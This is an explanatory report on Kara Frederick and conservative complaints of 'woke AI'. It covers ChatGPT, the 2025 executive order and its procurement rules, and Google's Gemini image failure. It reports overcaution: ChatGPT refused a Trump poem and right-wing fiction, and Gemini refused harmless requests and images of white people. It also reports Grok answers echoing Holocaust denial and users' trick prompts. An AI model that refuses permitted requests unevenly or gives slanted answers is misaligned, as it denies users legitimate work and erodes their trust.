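# Kara Frederick on political bias in generative AI and "woke AI"

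## Who is Kara Frederick, and what did critics mean by "woke AI"?

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy analyst. From 2021 to January 2025 she worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, where she directed the Tech Policy Center. From 2023 she argued, mostly in broadcast interviews, that artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry the values of the companies that build them. Other conservatives had begun making similar complaints soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. "Woke AI" is these critics' label for AI whose answers or refusals they think favor progressive views. They never agreed on a definition. Some meant a chatbot that refused a request from the right but fulfilled the equivalent request from the left, while others meant answers that explicitly took a progressive position, for instance on gender.

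### Career

Frederick came to technology policy from intelligence work. She spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense and deployed to Afghanistan three times to support special operations forces, according to her biography at the National Security Institute, a center at George Mason University's law school that made her a fellow. She then served as a senior intelligence analyst for a U.S. Naval Special Warfare Command. At Facebook, she helped create and lead a counterterrorism analysis program and headed the regional intelligence team at the company's California headquarters. She later worked on data privacy and digital surveillance as a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Her work at Facebook was in security, and the biography lists no experience building machine-learning systems or deciding what users may post.

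The Heritage Foundation (2021) announced Frederick's hiring on April 15, 2021, and presented its enlarged technology team as a response to threats ranging from "Big Tech censorship" to Chinese cyber activity. She left for government, and her financial disclosure form, reproduced in ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, gives January 2025 as the end of her Heritage job. The White House (2025) staff list for July 1, 2025, gives her the rank of special assistant to the president and lists her as a senior policy advisor working for the deputy chief of staff for policy, whom Axios' *Here are the highest paid White House staffers* (2025) identifies as Stephen Miller.

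### How a chatbot gets its behavior

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In February 2023, after weeks of complaints about bias, OpenAI explained the process in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). Training begins with raw text, much of it from the internet. The model learns to complete sentences such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___", and over billions of them it picks up grammar, many facts and some of the biases in the writing. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. By this point, the company has already chosen which text to include.

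Next, in fine-tuning, human reviewers follow the company's guidelines to rate possible answers to sample requests, and the model generalizes from those ratings to unrated requests. Some guidelines are narrow (OpenAI's example is "do not complete requests for illegal content"), while others are broad, such as an instruction to avoid taking sides on controversial topics. The company chooses the guidelines, the sample requests and the reviewers, and OpenAI acknowledged that the reviewers' backgrounds could also introduce bias. Even a rule with no political content can produce lopsided results, because the model may extend the pattern it learns from rated examples in ways the rule's writers did not foresee.

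A company also decides how much of its rulebook to write down and publish. In February 2023 OpenAI released only the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics. Users had no fuller document to consult until May 2024, when the company published one with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). It revised the document in February 2025. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), includes a "chain of command", an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Conflicts can arise because the company, or a business that builds a product on its model, can place hidden text ahead of the user's message to set a tone, rule out a subject or add a requirement. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* recommends using the *Model Spec* to check whether an odd answer is intentional.

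Filters are a separate layer of software that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* reported that ChatGPT ran behind moderation tools meant to limit racist and sexist output. The company again chooses what to block and how strictly, usually through its trust and safety staff, the teams that decide what a product will host, produce or refuse.

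Users see only the result of this process, and it is hard to tell from a refusal's wording whether it came from the raw text, the ratings, a hidden instruction or a filter. In early 2023, the two sides argued mostly about causes that neither could observe.

### The complaints of early 2023

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, tweeted that training AI to be "woke" amounted to training it to lie, and that the danger was "deadly" (The Daily Beast, *Why Woke Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*). In January, Nate Hochman, a staff writer at the conservative magazine National Review, published an article accusing ChatGPT of left-leaning bias, and the accusation spread from there. He mainly tested ChatGPT by asking for political fiction from both sides. In a follow-up for National Review (2023), he reported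 that it would write a story in which Hillary Clinton won the presidency, or in which voter suppression cost Stacey Abrams the 2018 race for governor of Georgia, but refused the right-wing counterparts, citing the danger of "misinformation". He also objected to some of its direct answers, including the statement that transgender women are women.

Hochman accepted that AI cannot be neutral about values but objected to how companies were choosing them. On gender, he cited a May 2022 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, while 38 percent said that a person's gender can differ from it. He argued that the values built into these systems should be a matter for open democratic discussion. But majority opinion is an awkward standard for a conservative critic, since it would also require chatbots to adopt progressive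 positions that poll well.

In Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*, Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, said that building any system involves political choices about whose values it represents, and that it was a mistake to imagine technology without them. Keyes and Hochman agreed on this but disagreed about whether the choices were good. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs raised a more serious objection to the evidence. He called the examples "anecdotal" because critics of such an open-ended system can pick out the answers that confirm their suspicions. He also feared that the dispute would distract from facial recognition errors, which mostly affect Black people and can influence whom the police arrest.

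The most famous example was less open to Michel's objection because it used paired prompts, which are identical except for the political side they name. Users asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Donald Trump and then for one admiring Joe Biden. It wrote the Biden poem and refused to write the Trump one. AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of news outlets, repeated the test from a new account on January 31, 2023 and got the same result, as it reported in *Biased AI?*. Fox News Digital also got the same result, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*.

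But the result did not always hold. After the Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed the two responses on air, other users pointed out that a slightly different wording would produce a Trump poem, according to The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias*. Fox's own checks gave mixed results. Its reporters confirmed that ChatGPT would not write an argument for using more fossil fuels. But when they asked it to define "woman", the reply included the phrase "adult human female", whereas the Daily Mail's test had produced a passage on gender identity. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a single exchange is weak evidence of a consistent tendency. The refusals to write a Trump poem also varied. AllSides received a remark about people associated with "divisive and controversial actions", and Fox received a statement that ChatGPT has no personal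 opinions. This variation suggests that the refusals were not a single stored reply written by an engineer, but training could still have made such refusals likely.

OpenAI's staff could not explain the poem either, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. Its sources said the company had never created a rule or training aimed at avoiding Trump. Semafor offered a possible explanation. Human raters had marked down inflammatory answers in general, and because much of the internet's writing about Trump is inflammatory, the model may have learned to avoid him too. If so, OpenAI's training caused the unequal treatment without anyone there ordering it. Semafor's account relies on unnamed insiders, and its explanation is a guess. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had collected examples of his own, thought that some of the disclaimers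 looked "hard coded" and that someone had a "thumb on the scale". Two weeks later OpenAI granted that many of the complaints were valid. It said its guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group, and that any biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". That is evidence of what the company says it intended. Finding out whether chatbots lean left overall, and whether fine-tuning makes them do so, requires measurement.

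The third example had no political counterpart to compare it with. On February 5, Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted an exchange in which he asked ChatGPT whether it would be acceptable to utter a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb from going off. ChatGPT answered that it never would be, as Villarreal (2023) reported in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*. The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro objected that it is wrong to put avoiding a slur above saving millions of people. Vice saw the exchange as only an elaborate trick to make a chatbot print the word. The exchange is better evidence of rigidity than of partisanship, because ChatGPT applied a rule against slurs, sensible in nearly every conversation, to an invented case where most people of any party would make an exception.

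Jake Denton, a research associate at Frederick's center, spoke for Heritage in this round. In *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a USA Today article of February 10, Guynn (2023) quoted him but not Frederick. Denton called the attempts to extract offensive words "very playful" and was more concerned about what would happen if a chatbot replaced Google and Wikipedia as the place people look things up. He agreed that no AI can be politically neutral, but held that OpenAI had "overcorrected": "They really made it favor the left perspective." He gave the newspaper no evidence of how the company had done this. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that training steers ChatGPT away from politically charged topics and makes it more careful in answers about marginalized groups. OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs on Twitter in 2016.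 Extra care about some groups could by itself tilt answers on contested questions, so OpenAI could have "overcorrected" without planning to favor the left.

### From social media to chatbots

Much of this was an older argument applied to a new product. Republicans had for years accused technology executives of suppressing conservative posts, and Guynn described the fear in early 2023 as one of "another Facebook". Heritage had hired Frederick with that dispute in mind. Critics soon applied the label to more than chatbots. President Biden had issued an order calling for AI that "advances equity", and that February the activist Christopher Rufo called this "a special mandate for woke AI", according to a Washington Post report. Flux's *Right-wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023) quotes the report to mock the complaint.

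The comparison with social media holds only in part. When Facebook removes a post, a speaker loses an audience and someone can contest the decision, but a chatbot's answer silences no other speaker. Semafor argued that critics wrongly pictured employees judging content piece by piece. It added that each answer goes to one person, and that answers so often wrong had about as much political weight as those of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Still, Semafor found worries like Denton's understandable for a future in which chatbots became accurate and replaced search engines. Slant is also harder to notice in a chatbot, which typically returns one composed answer, than in a social media feed, which still shows many voices after some posts are removed.

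In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, a New York Times column of July 2025, Roose listed House subpoenas to AI developers, an investigation by Missouri's attorney general and an executive order from President Trump against "woke AI". He compared them to the legal threats and hostile hearings that Republicans had earlier aimed at social media companies. Roose traced the complaints back at least to early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Founding Fathers, but the dispute over ChatGPT had begun a year earlier. Frederick was working in the White House when Trump issued the order, but the staff list, which gives titles and salaries, doesn't show whether she worked on it.

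### Frederick's own record on AI

George Mason's National Security Institute keeps a list of her public appearances, *Kara Frederick in the News*, with 45 entries, 42 of them from 2023 and 2024. TikTok appears in ten titles and AI in seven. The seven AI titles are mainly about competition with China, faked images and the general dangers of the technology. Only one of them contains the word "woke", and it is for a Fox Business interview about Google on February 27, 2024. The earliest AI title dates from April 18, 2023, two months after the Trump poem, and the list has nothing from the weeks of the ChatGPT quarrel. Titles are a rough guide, since an interview on another subject can also cover chatbots, and the list stops in September 2024, four months before she left Heritage.

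Most of the entries are interviews, mainly on Fox News and Fox Business, and little of their content is available as text. For one of them, Fox News provides only a sentence stating that Frederick discusses how AI is being used in the workplace. Her longer writing is on other subjects. The recent titles on her author page, the Heritage Foundation's *Kara Frederick*, include a report on TikTok and another on Big Tech and national security, each with a reading time of about half an hour. The only AI title there is a four-minute article from October 2023. She wrote it with Denton, who became technology chief of the Federal Trade Commission in February 2025, and it called for a larger American role in setting international AI standards, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025) noted. In September 2024 she gave Politico a five-question interview.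 Readers looking for her views on political bias depend largely on her brief answers to hosts' questions, under headlines that the broadcaster wrote.

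## What does Frederick argue, and what would she change?

Frederick makes her argument about AI and values across several texts, some of which predate ChatGPT. She argues that technology is not neutral, because the people who make it build their values into its design. Since a few large companies make the products that most people use, those companies' values reach the public, and in her view those values are left-wing.

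### The argument and its sources

Frederick made her opening claim most plainly in a written statement to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators as the 2024 primaries approached. "Technology is not neutral," she wrote, then contrasted American AI with Chinese services built to serve socialism. The statement, written in a personal capacity, was about faked recordings and targeted propaganda in elections. She did not defend the claim there and had little need to, since people on both sides of the ChatGPT dispute had accepted it in early 2023.

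The claim about design comes from a Heritage report on social media that she published almost ten months before ChatGPT's release. In *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, Frederick (2022) wrote that technology companies hide behind their algorithms to justify censorship, yet "programmers and other personnel dictate the design and implementation of those algorithms". Her point was that people at the company are still responsible when software buries a post. This argument fits a rule that someone has written down better than an unforeseen side effect of training. The company is still responsible for the side effect, but it is weak evidence of what the staff wanted.

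On the power of a few companies, she relied on the same report and a shorter companion article, *Now Is the Time for Conservatives to Combat Big Tech's Totalitarianism*. In the article, Frederick (2022) defined Big Tech as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, plus other companies that shape public discourse, and called them "global oligopolies". Her best example was Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Google and Apple dropped it from their app stores in January 2021, and it went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler's removal has no exact equivalent among chatbots, because a dissatisfied user can open a competitor's. Conservative social media companies have built their own chatbots, including Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examined. But Truth Search runs on an answer engine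 from another company, Perplexity, so Frederick could reply that rebranding another company's technology does not make a product independent.

Her conclusion that left-wing values reach the public also dates from 2022. Her evidence was about suspended accounts and removed posts. She cited a Columbia University researcher's finding that Twitter had suspended 21 prominent conservatives for every liberal, and a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, that found Twitter and Facebook censored Republican members of Congress 53 times as often as Democrats. These ratios show unequal treatment only if both groups broke the rules equally often, and she gave no figures on that. Chatbots are easier to test for unequal treatment because a tester can use paired prompts.

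Frederick's argument about social media applies to chatbots only if the political outlook of a company's staff persists through training and shows up in the chatbot's answers. She doesn't state this premise in her writing, but she took it for granted in February 2024 when she said Google's Gemini failure was "not an accident."

Two libertarian publishers criticized the 2022 report by name. Lancaster (2022), in *The Heritage Foundation Wants To Break the Internet*, accepted that some of her concerns were genuine but disagreed with her remedies. The Cato Institute was harsher, saying that the report contained factual errors and vague rhetoric and retreated from conservative support for free markets. Both were writing about social media, and no critic appears to have responded by name to her arguments about chatbots.

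### What she proposed for AI

Her main text on AI policy is a short October 2023 article she wrote with Jake Denton, which first appeared on Fox News. President Biden had promised to work with "our competitors" to put AI to good use. *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* (Frederick and Denton, 2023) argued in reply that cooperation would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. Much of the article describes what they thought those rules would permit, with examples such as a data system in Xinjiang that flags whole categories of people for detention and voice-recognition software that can pick out individual speakers in phone calls. They also counted 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries.

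They set "American values like openness and transparency" against this, and contrasted those values with a Chinese proposal from that summer that would require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values". The Chinese rule is an unusually clear case of what Frederick objects to, because a government has written down an ideology and told companies to build it in. Her complaint about American companies is harder to establish, since they deny having any such instruction.

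The article contains four proposals:

- The United States should take a larger part in the international bodies that set technical standards, where China has been gaining influence.
- American companies should open-source elements of their AI, meaning publish them for others to examine and reuse, so that outsiders can find and fix potential malicious uses. The example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of which the company released a smaller version in 2019.
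- The government, and Congress especially, should promote explainable AI, methods that let people understand how a system reached its output.
- People whom a system affects should be able to audit its behavior.

Frederick and Denton do not discuss political slant in chatbots in their AI article. They justified open-sourcing as a defense against misuse and as a way to establish American technology before China could ship its own. They argued for explainable AI because without it the world might see more systems like the Chinese algorithms that covertly sort people by ethnicity. Their proposals also include few details about how they would work. In 2022 Frederick had specified quarterly reports to the Federal Trade Commission, an option for unfiltered search results and, for companies claiming to be neutral, a signed personal statement from each executive and board member. The AI article includes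 no deadline, regulator or penalty, and it does not specify which parts of a model a company should publish.

Her statement to the senators repeated the calls for explainability, audits and open models. Her example of what an audit might uncover again concerned a harm other than political bias, a company training a model on sensitive personal data without authorization. She also recommended labels and watermarks for AI material in campaigns, stronger privacy protections, and AI tools to "detect, analyze, and disrupt disinformation". This last recommendation is in tension with her 2022 report, which treated "misinformation" rules as a form of viewpoint discrimination and called for platforms that enforced them to lose legal protection. She could answer that a forged video from a hostile government is different from an American's opinion about vaccines. But somebody would still have to decide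 what the tool counts as disinformation, and she did not trust companies to make that kind of decision.

On James Poulos's podcast *Zero Hour*, Frederick argued in favor of building values into technology. Blaze Media's *Can we win the tech cold war with China?* reports the conversation, in which she calls it a "strategic advantage" if Americans can "design these products with our values". She named transparency and openness as those values, and privacy as the problem to solve. If the United States and its allies solved it first, she thought, they could "dictate the design" of products that the rest of the world would want. She had used the same verb in 2022 as part of an accusation about what programmers do to algorithms.

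### Neutrality or different values?

If no technology is neutral, Frederick cannot consistently ask for a chatbot without values. That leaves two ways to read her, and her own words support each.

On one reading, Frederick wants to replace one set of values with another. She speaks of "our values", and she and Denton wanted the "explicit promotion" of an American vision based on human flourishing and individual liberty, in addition to openness and transparency. People disagree about what human flourishing requires, and that disagreement underlies many of the questions on which conservatives accuse chatbots of bias, such as abortion and gender. A chatbot built to promote one account of flourishing would take sides. The word "our" can cover nearly all Americans when the contrast is with the Chinese Communist Party, but not when it is with Google, because most of the engineers she criticizes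 also work in America and many of the people who disagree with Google's critics are American voters.

On the other reading, openness and transparency are values about procedure. They govern how a company builds a product and what it tells users, and they don't imply a position on abortion. Similarly, a debate moderator is not neutral about equal time or honest rules but can still be neutral between the candidates. Frederick could say that a chatbot's makers cannot avoid having values, but they can choose even-handedness as one of them and publish the rules they use. Her 2022 report has passages along these lines, such as her statement that if companies claim to act in a politically neutral manner, "then they should prove it".

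The procedural reading makes her position consistent, but transparency alone would not satisfy her. A company could be fully open by publishing a frankly progressive rulebook and training its chatbot to follow it, and users who disliked the result could go elsewhere. Frederick's 2022 proposals would still have penalized a social media company that behaved this way, because she wanted any platform that restricted content by political viewpoint to lose its immunity from lawsuits, even if it had disclosed the policy. So she was asking for equal treatment of viewpoints as well as honesty about rules. Equal treatment is a defensible demand that does not require a machine without values, but it needs a standard for which views deserve equal treatment and what counts as equal, and she did not offer one for chatbots.

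### What openness would reveal about slant

Her remedies would help most in explaining why a chatbot behaves as it does, such as why ChatGPT refused to praise Trump. Good explanations or the company's internal documents could show whether the refusal came from a written rule, a filter or a side effect of human ratings. But explainable AI works best on systems that make narrow decisions. An explanation of a loan model can rank a few dozen inputs and show, for example, that the model is using postcode as a proxy for race. A chatbot's answer is computed from billions of numbers, and any explanation short enough to read leaves most of them out.

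Open models also let researchers test for political lean more directly. In a July 2026 letter quoted in Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), more than 230 companies described open-weight models as models anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. A researcher with the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can send thousands of paired prompts without interference from the company's filters or hidden instructions. If the company has released both the base model and the fine-tuned one, the researcher can compare them to see at which stage a lean appears. GPT-2, the example Frederick chose, would not have helped with this because it was a base model, so publishing it revealed nothing about fine-tuning.

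Weights also leave out much of what she would want to know, including the instructions given to human raters and a list of the texts used in training. Companies can be vague about both. Hickok (2026), in a review of federal AI purchasing titled *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, pointed out that OpenAI describes GPT-5's training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and hired trainers. Nobody could work out the political balance of the sources from that description.

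An explanation also can't settle whether an answer is biased. Suppose an audit found that a chatbot refuses jokes about immigrants more often than jokes about bankers because raters had marked down insults to vulnerable groups. A conservative and a progressive could both accept that finding, yet the conservative could call it bias and the progressive ordinary decency. Openness would usefully give them the same facts to argue over, but they would still need to agree on how to measure political bias.

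### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

The federal government tried to set its own standard on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists three examples of the problem. One is plainly Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers. Another is a model that would not generate images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The third is a model's answer that it would be wrong to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

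No available record connects Frederick with the drafting of the order, which had more visible sources. In February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the administration would keep American AI "free from ideological bias". The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* described House Republicans' subpoenas to 15 technology companies and a speech on the subject by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

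Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models to manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

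Under those last conditions, a developer who never intended a slant has not broken the rule on intentional judgments, so if Semafor guessed correctly about the Trump poem, the rule would not have covered the poem. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as its specifications, test results or system prompt (the company's hidden instructions to the model). To that extent, the order follows the procedural reading of Frederick's position.

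The order overlaps with her proposals mostly in relying on disclosure. She wanted companies to publish parts of their models, whereas the order directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. She also wanted the people affected by a system to be able to audit it, but under the order vendors give their documents to the agency buying the system. Her 2022 plan would have changed the law for every large platform, while the order works through government purchasing and says Washington should be hesitant to regulate what private customers can buy.

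Detailed guidance followed on December 11, 2025, from Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, they must request four things from a vendor:

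- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, its data or the wider system
- materials that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. The vendor runs the test, however, and the agency does not have to ask for it. The guidance exempts national security systems, and agencies do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source license. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

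A law firm's analysis on Mondaq called the guidance relatively limited because it doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. But agencies must make the requirements a material condition of the contract, which lets them terminate it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system.

By late 2026 agencies were applying the policy unevenly. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory procedures on May 8, two months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for contract language and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Each part of the department can adjust the templates to the risk of a purchase.

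The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, instead removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its clause after vendors objected to the draft over the summer. One trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, had told the agency that contractors who merely operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity and, if the government asks, hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles. The government also keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington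 University, told Will (2026) that the cuts reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

The deeper objection is that a government test of neutrality is itself political. Brookings argued that no language model can be truly neutral and that the White House was promoting conservative values in the name of neutrality. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that governments should check models for bias but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An official could label a view ideological and refuse to buy from a company whose model expresses it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought the shorter GSA clause reduced the room for this but didn't eliminate it.

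Supporters of the order can fairly reply that any buyer must decide what it wants, and that a government that ignored slant when buying chatbots would be accepting whatever slant the vendor had chosen. But that reply does not address the order's definition of the problem, which lists "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and "transgenderism" among the ideas that count as DEI and names no right-wing dogma. A model that accurately summarized research on unconscious bias might satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle and still be suspected of violating its neutrality principle. Paired prompts would be a more even test because they apply the same measure to both sides. Brookings favored something similar, a shared industry standard that outside evaluators could check.

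Enforcement has raised the same doubt. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined others in warning the budget office that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, violated the order. They cited answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that echoed Holocaust denial. Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration was expanding its use of Grok. Although she was a party to the complaint, the case is a reasonable test of whether officials will apply the principles to a slant that does not come from the left.

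Frederick raised a version of this worry about government power in her own 2022 report. She wrote at length about the "growing symbiosis" between technology companies and the Biden administration, and she wanted Congress to stop officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. Federal buying rules are a milder form of influence, since the government is choosing tools for its own staff. But if a company retrains the chatbot it sells to everyone to keep a federal contract, officials will also have changed what the public reads.

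## Was Google's Gemini failure "not an accident", as Frederick said?

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced images of racially diverse Founding Fathers. Frederick responded with her most direct statement about political bias in AI: "This is not an accident." Google's staff did deliberately make the tool show a range of people. But there is no good evidence that anyone there wanted the historically false images that resulted, and the role of the company's politics is still disputed.

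### What happened in February 2024

At the start of the month, Google gave Gemini, formerly called Bard, the ability to create images of people. About two weeks later, users began posting results that were historically false. One widely shared post showed a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" and four results in colonial dress: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. A request for a pope returned an Indian woman and a Black man. Elon Musk helped spread the posts, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News. Other users got images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

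Users also complained about what Gemini would not draw. When the Media Research Center asked for a white scientist, Gemini refused, but it readily produced Black, Hispanic and Asian scientists, as the group's own site reported in NewsBusters' *Laura Ingraham Pans Google After Chatbot Failures Cost Google $90 Billion* (2024). Yet Gemini did produce white people for a Post reporter who asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a few others before Google switched the feature off. The Associated Press could not confirm which prompts produced the viral images, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Google soon admitted to both the false images and the refusals, so only their frequency remains in doubt.

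Jack Krawczyk, who led product work on Gemini, acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" on February 21. He added that Google designed the feature to "reflect our global user base", a remark quoted in Reason's *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus*. The next morning Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

Google published its explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), on February 23. In it, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular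 group.

By then the complaints had spread to Gemini's written answers, including one that equated Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $90 billion in market value on Monday, February 26. The following evening, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. Albergotti (2024) printed the full message in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Pichai did not explain in it what had caused the bias.

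### What Frederick said

Frederick was a guest on Fox News' *The Ingraham Angle* on the day the stock fell. The host, Laura Ingraham, had just shown old posts by Krawczyk. In a 2018 post, he had written that white privilege was real, and Ingraham said he had also called racism the top value Americans seek to uphold. Frederick said the failure was no accident, then continued, "Technology is not neutral, it reflects the biases implicit in Jack's tweets". She added, "That echo chamber thought that this was just fine," and called the problem "systemic".

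The quotations come from NewsBusters, which printed a few of her sentences and joined them with its own summary. According to that summary, she also said Google would have been aware of the problems, but the site doesn't quote her saying so. No recording or transcript turned up for the segment, or for an interview she gave Fox Business the next day, which the National Security Institute lists as "Google's 'woke' culture is driving its AI code". That title fits what she had told Ingraham, but she may not have used those words. The claim about Google's purpose came from another guest on Ingraham's program, Mike Davis, who accused the company of using AI "to promote their political agenda".

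"Not an accident" can carry at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Someone at Google intended these images.** A message asking for historical figures of a different race would support this, as would a record of someone approving such pictures in testing.
- **Google deliberately adjusted the tool to show more diversity, and the adjustment misfired.** The hidden instructions would show this, as would an admission by the company.
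- **Google's culture kept staff from noticing the fault or objecting to it.** The best evidence would be warnings that employees withheld, or managers ignored, for political reasons. It would also help to know whether companies with different cultures avoided the mistake.

Frederick's remark about an echo chamber is closest to the claim about culture, since people who think a result is "just fine" did not necessarily set out to produce it. Her opening sentence on its own suggests a stronger claim.

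### Did anyone intend the images?

Other conservatives made the stronger claim explicitly. Stepman (2024), in *Google’s Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers*, wrote that Gemini "was programmed and designed to be this way". Stewart Baker also argued on his technology law podcast that the images were deliberate (Baker (2024), in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*).

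Stepman's one useful piece of evidence came from asking Gemini for diverse Zulu warriors. He got only Black men and women, although Gemini was putting Black and Asian people among the Vikings. This suggests the adjustment worked in only one direction. But a correction meant to offset an excess of white faces would do that even if its designers had never thought about Vikings, so the test is weak evidence of what they wanted from historical scenes.

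Google's leaders denied any such intention. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in early March that the image failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*), though a company in trouble would say that whether or not it was true. The stronger evidence is that Google had nothing obvious to gain from pictures that embarrassed it worldwide, and that even hostile reporters did not find a plan. Mike Solana interviewed many Google employees for a scathing article, *Google's Culture of Fear*, and none could identify a person responsible. His sources described the image system in detail without mentioning any instruction to change history.

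### The adjustment that misfired

The evidence is much stronger that a deliberate adjustment went wrong, because Google itself said so. Companies make such adjustments because image models reproduce the imbalances in the pictures they learn from. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, for "a successful person" 20 times, and every image showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. In an earlier Washington Post test, another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, depicted people receiving social services only as non-white, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients were white. Google had seen the problem in early prototypes of Gemini's image generator, which produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025).

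So Google had a real defect to fix, and a user in Lagos or Delhi who asks for a picture of a doctor has good reason to want it fixed. But someone has to make a value judgment about which imbalances to correct and how far. Frederick's general argument holds up well here, because Google's staff had written an instruction to add diversity.

Solana's unnamed sources explained how the instruction worked. When a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that rewrote it to add diversity. A request for "an auto mechanic" might become separate requests for an Asian mechanic, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Google had trained the rewriting model on examples from another language model, which worked from a diversity statement several pages long. The image generator then checked the rewritten requests against safety rules,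 drew the pictures and checked them again. One source said the team spent about half of its engineering hours on adding diversity.

This arrangement would explain the historically false images. If the rewriting model treats "a German soldier in 1943" like "an auto mechanic", the image generator receives a request for an Asian German soldier and draws one. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests in this way. She also suggested that the system might generate more pictures than it displays and put those with darker skin first. Both methods would operate after the model was trained.

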